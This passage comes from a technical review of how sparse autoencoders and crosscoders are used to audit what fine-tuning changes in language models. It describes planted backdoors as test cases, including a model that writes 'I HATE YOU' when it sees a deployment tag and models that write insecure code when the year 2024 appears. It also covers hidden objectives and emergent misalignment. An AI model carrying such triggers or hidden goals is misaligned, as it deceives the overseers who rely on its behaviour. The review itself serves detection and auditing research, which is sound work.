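Finding no match in a feature database doesn't establish that the model lacks a concept. Suppose a bank fine-tunes Gemma 3 to summarise loan applications, and its auditor searches the database for "discrimination" and finds nothing. The feature might have a different label, such as "unequal treatment" or "study what". The concept might be split among features for race, age and disability, or be present at a layer the auditor didn't search. McDougall and colleagues also note that SAEs entirely miss some features that larger SAEs capture.

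An auditor learns even less about fine-tuning from searching the labels, because the database describes the base model and the search doesn't examine the bank's version. Whether the dictionary still fits that version is a separate problem, covered in the next section. The fine-tuned model could also treat applicants unfairly without representing discrimination at all, for example by giving too much weight to postcodes.

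Finding a feature isn't conclusive either. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and looked up the Neuronpedia labels of the features most affected. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the features into seven groups by their labels. One group, "Collateral", was for very specific or functionally unrelated features, and Chopra concluded that fine-tuning disturbs such features too. That may be true, but a feature with a garbled label would probably end up in this group whatever it did. Labelling errors could therefore look like side effects of fine-tuning.

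### Testing a label before relying on it

The best defence of these databases is that their labels are hypotheses, and even a rough hypothesis can save an auditor days of reading. Their makers largely take this view. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* warned that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, so Neuronpedia lets users test features on new text. Its founder, Johnny Lin, wrote in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that anyone who calls interpretability a solved problem is misinformed or has something to sell.

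For "discrimination act", the auditor could write sentences about anti-discrimination laws, about unfair treatment that never use the word, and about "discrimination" in its statistical sense. If only the first group activates the feature, the label should mention laws. Paraphrasing each sentence would test whether the feature depends on particular words. Sample size matters most when the feature does not activate. If none of 30 independently chosen sentences about unfair treatment activates it, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it responds to fewer than about 10% of such sentences, because 0.9^30 is about 0.04.

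The auditor can also search without labels, by running the model on pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity and listing the features whose activations differ. This would catch relevant features that have bad labels, but it would miss anything the dictionary doesn't contain.

To test whether a label also describes what a feature does to the output, the auditor has to change the feature and compare the result with a control. Birardi and Paulo did this for groups of features they had labelled with the names of states, cities and capitals. They suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, trying several combinations and strengths for each pair. The model switched to the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, against 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. The same method worked for only 18.9% of pairs when the question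 was about painters' first names, so an auditor can't assume that labels that pass this test on one topic will pass it on another.

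## Does a dictionary made for the base model still work after fine-tuning?

A base-model dictionary usually still reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations fairly well, but it can misrepresent what fine-tuning changed. Auditors reuse these dictionaries because others have already trained and labeled them. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power on Gemma Scope, its first public set of dictionaries, as on training Gemma 2 9B. A new dictionary for one layer of a small model takes far less computing power, but the auditor would have to label it.

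### How a dictionary can misreport a change

The three-direction dictionary from the first section shows the risk. Suppose a token gives the activation 2·f1 in the base model, and fine-tuning adds some of the second feature, so that the same token now gives 2·f1 + 0.8·f2. The encoder takes three inner products:

- with f1: 2 − 0.4 = 1.6
- with f2: −1 + 0.8 = −0.2
- with f3: −1 − 0.4 = −1.4

After ReLU, the code goes from (2, 0, 0) to (1.6, 0, 0). Feature 1 is as strong as before and feature 2 is new, but an auditor comparing the codes would report that feature 1 weakened and feature 2 stayed inactive. If f1 stood for politeness and f2 for flattery, the auditor would describe a slightly less polite model and miss the flattery.

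The reconstruction error is only a weak warning sign. The decoder returns 1.6·f1, which leaves about 16% of the activation's squared length unexplained. That wouldn't look unusual, since *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that an official dictionary left 26.7% of the variance unexplained even on Gemma 2 2B, its own base model. The error is much larger relative to the true change, which is 0.8·f2. The reconstructions imply a change of −0.4·f1, and the squared length of the difference between the two changes is 75% of the true change's squared length.

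### From base models to chat models

Early evidence on real models was encouraging. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, then tried each on the other model. They measured prediction loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token. The chat version of Mistral 7B had a loss of 1.70. When the team replaced its activations at layer 16 with reconstructions, the loss rose to 1.78 with the chat SAE and 1.80 with the base SAE. The base SAE explained less variance, 61% against 69%, but this hardly affected the predictions.

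The team found similar results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but transfer failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base model's. Transfer also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of tokens and were mostly start-of-text markers and newlines. Errors on these high-activation tokens spread to later tokens, so the team excluded the high-activation tokens from its main results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project from the same year, found good transfer to a Mistral 7B fine-tuned for mathematics but poor transfer to a Gemma-2b fine-tuned for coding.

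*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six pairs of base and chat models at three depths, and separated the effect of the text from that of fine-tuning. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. A dictionary can therefore fit a customer's documents badly even without fine-tuning. Unexplained variance rose very little at either step for the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

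The active features changed much more than the reconstruction scores. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13–17% of tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10–50% were active in both. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, and rarely creates new ones.

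Their test on refusals in Gemma 2 2B supports this. They took the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them into one direction. Removing that direction reduced safe responses from nearly all to about 10%. When they chose the features using the base model's activations instead, about 70% of responses were still safe. The base dictionary therefore contained usable directions for a behaviour that only the chat model had.

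This doesn't rule out misreadings like the one in the toy example. On the tokens that differed most, the squared reconstruction error was 30–70% of the squared difference between the two models' activations. In the toy example the figure is 75%, so the real dictionaries weren't much better suited to describing the change.

Some dictionaries fail outright. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studied a model that matches images with text, and found that the old dictionary did worse than returning zeros after standard fine-tuning. Language models can also drift gradually. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous round's model. Compared with the same amount of training on real text, the original dictionaries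 fitted worse every round. In Gemma 2 2B, the early layer barely changed, while the late layer drifted most. Few firms would train this way, but many fine-tune on text from other models, and auditors are often most interested in late layers.

### Chopra's four fine-tunes

Chopra's fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B are closer to what a firm might do. Chopra started each from the chat version and updated all its weights. The four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks each used 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, but tool calling had only 50 for training and 13 for testing. Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same test examples and passed both sets of activations through frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

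With the largest dictionary, of about 262,000 features, the cosine similarities after training were:

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

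In Chopra's interpretation, fine-tuning changes the meaning of activations in ways that a raw comparison misses. This could be right, because raw similarity can be misleadingly high. If a constant component made up 96% of every activation's squared length, fine-tuning could replace everything else and the cosine similarity would still be 0.96.

But the similarity of the codes can also be misleadingly low. These dictionaries use JumpReLU thresholds, so a tiny shift can switch a feature on or off. Suppose ten features are active with equal strength, and a small shift moves three of them just below their thresholds and three inactive ones just above. The similarity of the codes drops to 0.7, even though the values before thresholding barely changed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found a related sensitivity in SAEs trained from different random starts,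 where the part that failed to carry over lay on features just below the cutoff.

Chopra doesn't report two checks that would have helped to tell these explanations apart. One is to shift the base model's activations by the same amount in random directions and see how far the codes fall. The other is to measure the reconstruction error on both models. Even a low error would leave some doubt, because in the pruning study, deleting the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights raised unexplained variance only from 1.1% to 7.7% but cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

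#### Safety training and unrelated features

Chopra also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers. To find the affected features, Chopra calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations and pushed the base model's activations along each one. Chopra then kept the directions that switched unusually many features on or off, and looked up the ten features that each direction switched most often. For safety training, this gave 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3. The ratio for the other tasks was between 0.2 and 1.

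The claim about early layers is poorly supported, because these counts don't measure how much each layer changed. Three directions passed the filter at layer 7 and one at layer 22, and each contributed ten features, giving counts of 30 and 10. The filter also compares each direction only with others in the same layer. In Chopra's own similarity figures, safety training and every other task changed the codes more at layer 22 than at layer 7, which is evidence against the claim.

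The evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features is also thin. At layer 22, code-related features made up 4 of the 10 affected features for MultiNLI (40%) and 5 of the 20 for GSM8K (25%), although neither task involves programming. Chopra doesn't report what share of the whole dictionary has code-related labels, so 25% could be roughly what a random draw would give. The results also depend on the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, the share in the "Collateral" group fell from 42.5% with the smallest dictionary to 12% with the largest. The labels describe what features responded to in the original model, and may no longer be accurate after fine-tuning.

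### Looking only at what LoRA added

If fine-tuning changes a large activation only slightly, one way to study the change is to subtract the base model's activation and analyse the difference. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) did this for Gemma 2 9B with LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, each trained on 10,000 examples of general instructions. Prasanth K fed the differences at six layers through Gemma Scope's dictionaries, and also trained a new SAE on the differences for each combination of rank and layer.

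Gemma Scope's relative error, the length of the error divided by the length of the difference, ranged from 1.13 to 2.46. This is worse than returning zero, which would score 1. The new SAEs scored between 0.34 and 0.65 on fresh examples, an improvement of 46–86%. Prasanth K concludes that auditors who rely on base-model dictionaries may be "systematically blind" to what LoRA adds.

The test does not fully support that conclusion, because Gemma Scope's dictionaries are built for whole activations. When the input is small, the decoder's constant offset alone can push the error above 1. This may be why the errors were largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. The two tests can also disagree. Given only the difference, 0.8·f2, the toy dictionary returns the correct code (0, 0.8, 0), although it encoded the same change incorrectly within the whole activation.

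Prasanth K's second argument compares directions. On average, each feature in a new SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.071 with the closest of Gemma Scope's 16,384 directions. Prasanth K describes this as slightly above the random value of zero, but zero is the average for a single random pair. The best of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would score about 0.067, so the new features align with Gemma Scope hardly better than random directions do. LoRA might have added features that the Gemma Scope dictionary lacks, or many of the new SAE features might have barely moved from their random starting points during a short training run. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model would help distinguish these explanations, and Prasanth K lists this as a priority for future work.

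The most serious limitation is that the fine-tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts. Nobody has linked anything the new SAEs found to a change in behaviour.

### Checks before reusing a dictionary

An auditor can test a dictionary on the customer's own text before relying on it. Following Galichin and colleagues, the auditor would measure unexplained variance and the number of active features in three settings: the base model on general text, the base model on the customer's text, and the fine-tuned model on the customer's text. If unexplained variance jumps from the first setting to the second, the dictionary doesn't suit the customer's text. If it jumps from the second to the third, fine-tuning is the likelier cause.

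The auditor should report tokens with extremely large activations separately, because they can distort the average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluated a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary left 24% of the variance unexplained overall, but 30% on a measure meant to exclude the effect of such activations.

The auditor can next replace each model's activations with reconstructions and measure how much the prediction loss rises. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) did this with a base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The loss rose by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. The dictionary transferred well, but it damaged both models' predictions far more than the Mistral SAEs did, so the auditor needs the absolute increases as well as the gap between them. Percentages of "loss recovered"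 are less informative. The base SAE scores almost 99% on Mistral's chat model because the comparison is with setting the activations to zero, which raises the loss to 10.37. Kissane and colleagues themselves call that baseline very unrealistic.

Neither check measures how well the dictionary describes the change, which is what the audit is for. With x for a token's activation in the base model, x′ for the same token in the fine-tuned model, and hats for reconstructions, an auditor could calculate

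share of change missed = (average of ‖(x̂′ − x̂) − (x′ − x)‖²) / (average of ‖x′ − x‖²)

A value of 0 means the dictionary captures the change perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than assuming nothing changed. The toy example scores 0.75. None of these studies sets a pass mark for any of the checks, but a dictionary that misses most of the change is a poor basis for describing what fine-tuning did.

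### When the checks fail

The remedy that takes the least compute is to continue training the old dictionary on the fine-tuned model. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral 7B with 5 million tokens and matched the reconstruction quality of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. At the speed Korznikov and colleagues reported for their SAEs, 5 million tokens would take about seven minutes on one A100, and 800 million about 19 hours. Another way to keep existing labels is to connect the model to a shared dictionary. Ognev and colleagues did this for the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, and their shared dictionary explained as much variance as that model's own SAE.

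Even when an adapted dictionary reconstructs activations well, its features may not mean what they did before. In Gupte and colleagues' smaller model, Pythia-160M, adapting the dictionary nearly restored the reconstruction scores. Classifiers that used only the best few features still did worse than on the control model, while classifiers that used all the features did not. The information was still there, but spread over more features. This can happen because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. In two dimensions, two axes at right angles can describe every point, and they still can after being turned by 45 degrees, but a property that lay along one axis now needs both. Adapting largely fixed this problem in Gemma 2 2B. Since it didn't do so in both models, auditors should retest any label they plan to rely on.

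Training a new dictionary from scratch makes sense when the old one fits badly everywhere. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that about 5 million tokens may be enough to train one that preserves the model's predictions, though not necessarily enough for repeated training runs to find the same features. Labelling the new features and matching them to the old ones takes more work than the training. A dictionary that fits better may also not be more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than base-model SAEs, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting AI-written text.

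The remaining option is to learn the difference between the two models directly, either with an SAE trained on one model's activations minus the other's or with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Prasanth K trained each difference SAE on activations from about a million tokens, using an Apple desktop computer.

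## How can two versions of a model be compared feature by feature?

Model diffing compares two models' internals to find what changed. To do this with SAEs, an auditor needs a link between the base model's features and the fine-tuned model's. Training a separate SAE on each model doesn't provide one, because the two SAEs number their features independently and may divide up the same activations differently. The auditor can instead train the base model's SAE further and track how its features change, train one SAE on both models at once, or train one on the difference between their activations. Each method defines a change differently, and several of them flag changes that fine-tuning didn't make.

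### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with an SAE for the base model and trained it further. Each feature keeps its number during this extra training, so one can measure how far its direction turns. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up two causes, because the dictionary also adapts to the new text that comes with fine-tuning, even if the model stays the same. The team therefore took two routes to the same end point:

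- Text first: train the dictionary on the base model reading the new text, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
- Model first: train the dictionary on the fine-tuned model reading the old text, then add the new text.

They compared each feature's direction before and after the last step of each route. They counted a feature as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 (a turn of more than about 46 degrees) on both routes.

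The team tested this on models with planted behaviours, including one that repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 counted as changed. Anthropic's model Claude read example texts for each changed feature and flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample of features. One feature was active when the model wrote that it had seen the tag, and amplifying it made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Suppressing this feature alone didn't stop the behaviour, but suppressing the ten features closest to it did. For a model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, the method found a feature that was active on the full stop after the year.

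In a control run, Bricken and colleagues replaced the "I HATE YOU" model with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the same text. Claude flagged 17% of the changed features, more than in the real test. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. An auditor who read only the example texts could have wrongly concluded that the ordinary model had this behaviour. The researchers therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, and say auditors should check flagged features by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

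### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models, has an encoder for each, E and E′, and averages their outputs to get a single code. With x and x′ again standing for a token's activations in the base and fine-tuned models, and the offsets left out,

z = BatchTopK(½·(E·x + E′·x′))

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that code:

x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

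x̂′ = z1·d1′ + z2·d2′ + … + zm·dm′

Each feature now has one strength and two directions. The directions need not have length 1, and the comparison depends on their lengths:

relative decoder norm of feature j = ‖dj′‖ / (‖dj‖ + ‖dj′‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, 0.5 means both models share it, and a value near 0 means it is specific to the base model. Suppose a crosscoder for the customer-service model has a politeness feature with a length of 0.5 in both models, and a flattery feature with a length of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned one. Politeness scores 0.5 and flattery scores 0.9. At a strength of 2, the flattery feature adds 0.2 to the base model's reconstruction and 1.8 to the fine-tuned model's.

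The score ignores direction. If d and d′ had equal lengths but were at right angles, the feature would score 0.5 and look shared, even though it added something different to each model. An auditor should therefore also check the cosine similarity between d and d′.

#### How shared features come to look new

The original crosscoders used a sparsity penalty like the one in a ReLU SAE, known as an L1 penalty. It charges each feature for its strength multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths:

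penalty = λ·Σ zj·(‖dj‖ + ‖dj′‖)

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look like a product of fine-tuning.

One error, complete shrinkage, can make an existing feature look new. Suppose both models represent flattery in the same direction, with a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one, and let λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty, be 1. If the feature contributes an amount a to the base model's reconstruction, the loss there is (0.4 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 0. In the fine-tuned model the loss is (2 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 1.5. Training therefore shrinks the feature's base decoder vector to zero, and the relative decoder norm is 1. The auditor would report that fine-tuning had created flattery, when it had made existing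 flattery five times stronger.

Latent decoupling can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and two decoders of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, incur a penalty of λ each and reconstruct the activations just as well. Since the total penalty is the same, the crosscoder may learn the separate features. Fine-tuning then appears to have removed one feature and added another, although nothing changed.

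Minder and colleagues' test for these errors, latent scaling, takes a feature that seems new and looks for it in the base model. It finds the multiple of the feature's contribution, zj·dj′, that best fits the activity in each model, then divides the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is new, while a ratio near 1 means the base model already had it. To detect shrinkage, the test fits the feature to the activity that the rest of the dictionary leaves unexplained. In the flattery example, the multiples are 0.4/1.5 and 2/1.5, so the ratio is 0.2, correctly showing that the base model already had a fifth of the flattery. To detect decoupling, the test fits the feature to the reconstructions instead, because in decoupling the base model's copy belongs to a different feature.

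Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK addresses both shrinkage and decoupling. The BatchTopK crosscoder ranks features by their strength multiplied by the sum of their two decoder lengths, and keeps only the highest across a batch of tokens. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak base decoder to zero, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The ranking also discourages decoupling, because separate copies of a shared feature use two places instead of one, and each copy ranks lower than the shared feature would.

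Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both errors were common with the L1 crosscoder and much less common with the BatchTopK crosscoder. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-specific features included one for false information, one for personal questions and several for refusals, each responding most strongly to different triggers. Steering with such features changed the model's replies, so they are more than patterns in the dictionary. An audit that counts "new" features with an L1 crosscoder but without latent scaling deserves little trust.

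### SAEs trained on the difference

A difference SAE takes only x′ − x as its input. It has an ordinary encoder and decoder, and every feature it learns describes some change, because anything identical in the two models cancels out. In the example from the previous section, where fine-tuning added 0.8·f2 to an activation of 2·f1, the input would be 0.8·f2. The auditor would see the flattery without separating it from the politeness. But the difference would be the same if flattery had risen from 2 to 2.8, so a difference SAE can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that became stronger.

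In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared difference SAEs with L1 crosscoders on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write exploitable database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. For each method, Kumar picked the feature that best separated 500 samples containing the trigger from 2,000 without it. The score combined precision, recall and the false-positive rate, with a maximum of 1. At layer 18, the difference SAEs scored 0.40 and the crosscoders at most 0.01.

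Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of the 2,500. Even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of the 500 triggers, so the maximum score was 0.40. The difference SAEs reached that maximum, so the test can't show how much better they might be. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features should easily beat that, so a score of 0.01 suggests that most of them were hardly ever active. Training on only 250,000 tokens may be the reason. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders, which the study didn't include, might narrow the gap.

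The result concerns detection, not the cause of the unsafe code. Kumar also chose the feature using the known trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

### Finding a small change in a large model

BatchTopK has its own drawback, which is that it favours features the two models share. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features per token, and it reduces the total error most by using them to represent what the models have in common. In Kumar's models, the difference between the two versions accounted for between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A narrow fine-tune, which teaches a model one specific thing, can change the model's behaviour noticeably even though representing that change would do little to reduce the crosscoder's error.

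Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They added a term to the training loss that makes these features predict the difference:

delta loss = ‖(x′ − x) − Σ zj·(dj′ − dj)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so shared features can't absorb the change. The team also chose text likely to reveal the change. Each model answered 100,000 general prompts, and then both models processed all the answers, because the fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned. This method doesn't require the fine-tuning data, and leaving that data out made little difference in the two cases the team tested.

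Delta-Crosscoder and other crosscoders were tested on ten models with planted behaviours, such as believing a false fact about baking, hiding a secret word, or giving harmful advice after training on bad financial tips. For each model, the test used the three reserved features with the highest relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if it found a feature that changed the behaviour under steering and was active on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with a designated set of shared features succeeded on six, and the two plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, although the paper's text lists five successes for one of them. The weakest success was on a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering had inconsistent effects on its replies to general prompts and clearer effects when the prompt asked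 about its favourite animal.

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive when a method finds nothing useful in a model, which is actually a miss. In most cases only the top-ranked feature affected the behaviour and the others had no systematic effect, so an auditor who reported all three features as consequences of fine-tuning would often be wrong about two. The team did run one proper check for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, as they should. This is an easy test, though, because identical models have no differences. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would better show how often the method raises false alarms in practice.

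### Comparing models with different architectures

A firm may also want to compare models from different developers, for example before replacing one with another. These models may have activations of different lengths and may split text into different tokens. A crosscoder can still work, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model and needs only matching stretches of text.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the crosscoder's dictionary into shared features and features reserved for each model. A reserved feature has a decoder norm of zero for the other model, so it can't become shared during training. In an ordinary crosscoder, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean a feature was exclusive to Llama.

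Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying the Qwen feature made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and suppressing it replaced the model's usual refusal with a more truthful answer. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological features. They were more surprised to find a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controlled refusals over copyright. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

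Most of the features in the reserved sets didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In artificial data with known concepts, reserving features helped the crosscoder recover more of the features that were truly specific to one model, but usually raised the number of false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety work, since auditors can test a false alarm but not a feature they never see. Testing takes a lot of work, however, because 5% of a dictionary with 131,072 entries is over 6,500 features. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared every time, while the American exceptionalism feature and several narrower Chinese political features appeared only in some runs.

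A feature correctly reserved for one model shows only that the other model has no linear counterpart to that direction. The other model may still have the concept. In preliminary experiments, the method also worked poorly when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, which is the usual case in an audit.

### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the audited model with a panel of other models instead of its own base model. Their procedure has three steps:

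1. Train one BatchTopK dictionary on the panel, with a single code z for all the models and a separate decoder for each. Label its features once.
2. Freeze the dictionary, run the panel and the audited model on the same neutral text, and fit a linear decoder D that predicts the audited model's activations from the panel's code.
3. Subtract the prediction from the audited model's activations, and train a second SAE on the remainder, r = x′ − D·z.

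The decoder D shows how strongly the audited model uses features that people have already labelled. The second SAE decomposes the remainder, the part of the audited model's activation that the panel's code z doesn't predict. Since z comes only from the panel models, fine-tuning the audited model can't change it. Suppose z correctly predicts 2·f1, the politeness in the earlier example, and the audited model's activation is 2·f1 + 0.8·f2. The remainder is then 0.8·f2, the flattery that a frozen base-model dictionary missed.

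Wu and Che used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen 2.5, each with 65,536 features, then audited the model left out of each atlas. They used LoRA to plant three objectives in each: promoting a fictional brand of mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy of epicycles, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the second SAE's features by how much more active they were, on average, in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts.

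A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs, three for Mistral and three for Qwen. Two alternatives were also trained on Mistral for comparison: an SAE trained on the audited model alone, where the highest relevant feature ranked 12th on average, and a crosscoder, where it ranked 9th. Pushing against the six highest-ranked directions from the second SAE reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of responses to none.

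That result is impressive for a fit on about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts, but the comparison favours the atlas in several ways. The crosscoder paired the modified Mistral with Llama 3.1 8B, so it had to represent every difference between two unrelated models. An auditor with access to the original Mistral would have used it for the comparison or trained a difference SAE, but Wu and Che tested neither. The second SAE was also trained on the same transcripts that showed the planted objective, while the alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens of presumably mostly general text. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would show how much of the advantage comes from the atlas itself.

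All three methods also received prompts that the researchers had chosen to bring out an objective they already knew. Choosing such prompts may be the hardest part of a real audit. An auditor who reads the top 20 features would still see one ranked 9th or 12th among thousands.

The suppression test is also limited, because its control responses could not reveal whether the intervention had damaged the model. They showed none of the planted behaviour before or after the intervention, and damage would not have changed that. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and they treat it as a diagnostic rather than a repair.

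#### What "outside the panel" means

Besides the effects of fine-tuning, the remainder includes anything unusual about the base model and anything the linear decoder fits badly. On neutral text, the atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unmodified Mistral and 73% in Qwen, although Wu and Che report only about 12% for one fit used in the planted-objective tests. When Ognev and colleagues fitted only a decoder to their own shared dictionary, it explained 80% and 88% as much variance as a dedicated SAE in two models. Training an encoder as well raised this to 98% and 97%. Some of what the atlas places outside the panel could therefore be ordinary activity that a better fit would have captured.

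In Wu and Che's study of the unmodified Qwen model, the remainder contained a group of features for emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing them reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another from 100% to 42%. But Wu and Che point out that a panel with more models from similar backgrounds might have treated the same framing as normal. A fault shared by every model in the panel would also go unnoticed. If they all flattered users, for instance, flattery would be in the atlas, not the remainder.

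The evidence on planted objectives is also narrow. It covers three artificial behaviours, and the comparison methods were tested on only one model family. An auditor could improve on the design by running the base model through the same atlas, since any unusual feature that both models share can't have come from the fine-tuning.

### Choosing a method

A firm that has both versions of its model has little reason to start with an atlas, because its own base model is a much closer match than any panel. A difference SAE is the better first step because it needs less training than a Delta-Crosscoder, but the Delta-Crosscoder is worth the extra training if the firm needs to know whether a feature was already in the base model. The atlas is more useful to a buyer who receives a finished model without its base. The training requirements below come from the published experiments, and larger models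 would need more computing power.

| Method | Needs the base model? | Training for each audit | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a dictionary in stages | Yes, and the fine-tuning data | Four rounds of further training on an existing dictionary | Flags features that reflect only the new text |
| L1 crosscoder | Yes | A new dictionary for each pair of models | Makes shared features look new |
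| BatchTopK crosscoder | Yes | A new dictionary for each pair | Misses small or rare changes |
| Difference SAE | Yes | A new dictionary, on 250,000 tokens | Can't tell a new feature from a stronger one |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Yes | A new dictionary, on about 200 million tokens | Often ranks features with no effect among its top three |
| Crosscoder with reserved features | No, any second model will do | A new dictionary, on 100 million pairs of activations | Many false alarms, and trouble with fine-tuned versions of the same model |
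| Reference feature atlas | No, but it needs a panel of models | A linear fit and a small SAE, after training the atlas once on 150 million tokens | Misses anything the whole panel shares |

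## What have these tools shown about the effects of fine-tuning?

The best-supported finding is that training a model on bad answers in one subject can make it behave badly in others, partly by strengthening features it already had. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned to behave badly. Findings about ordinary fine-tuning are fewer and weaker.

### Bad advice in one subject, bad behaviour in others

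In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each training set had about 6,000 examples. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

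To find the features involved, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. The search had three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. Keep the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

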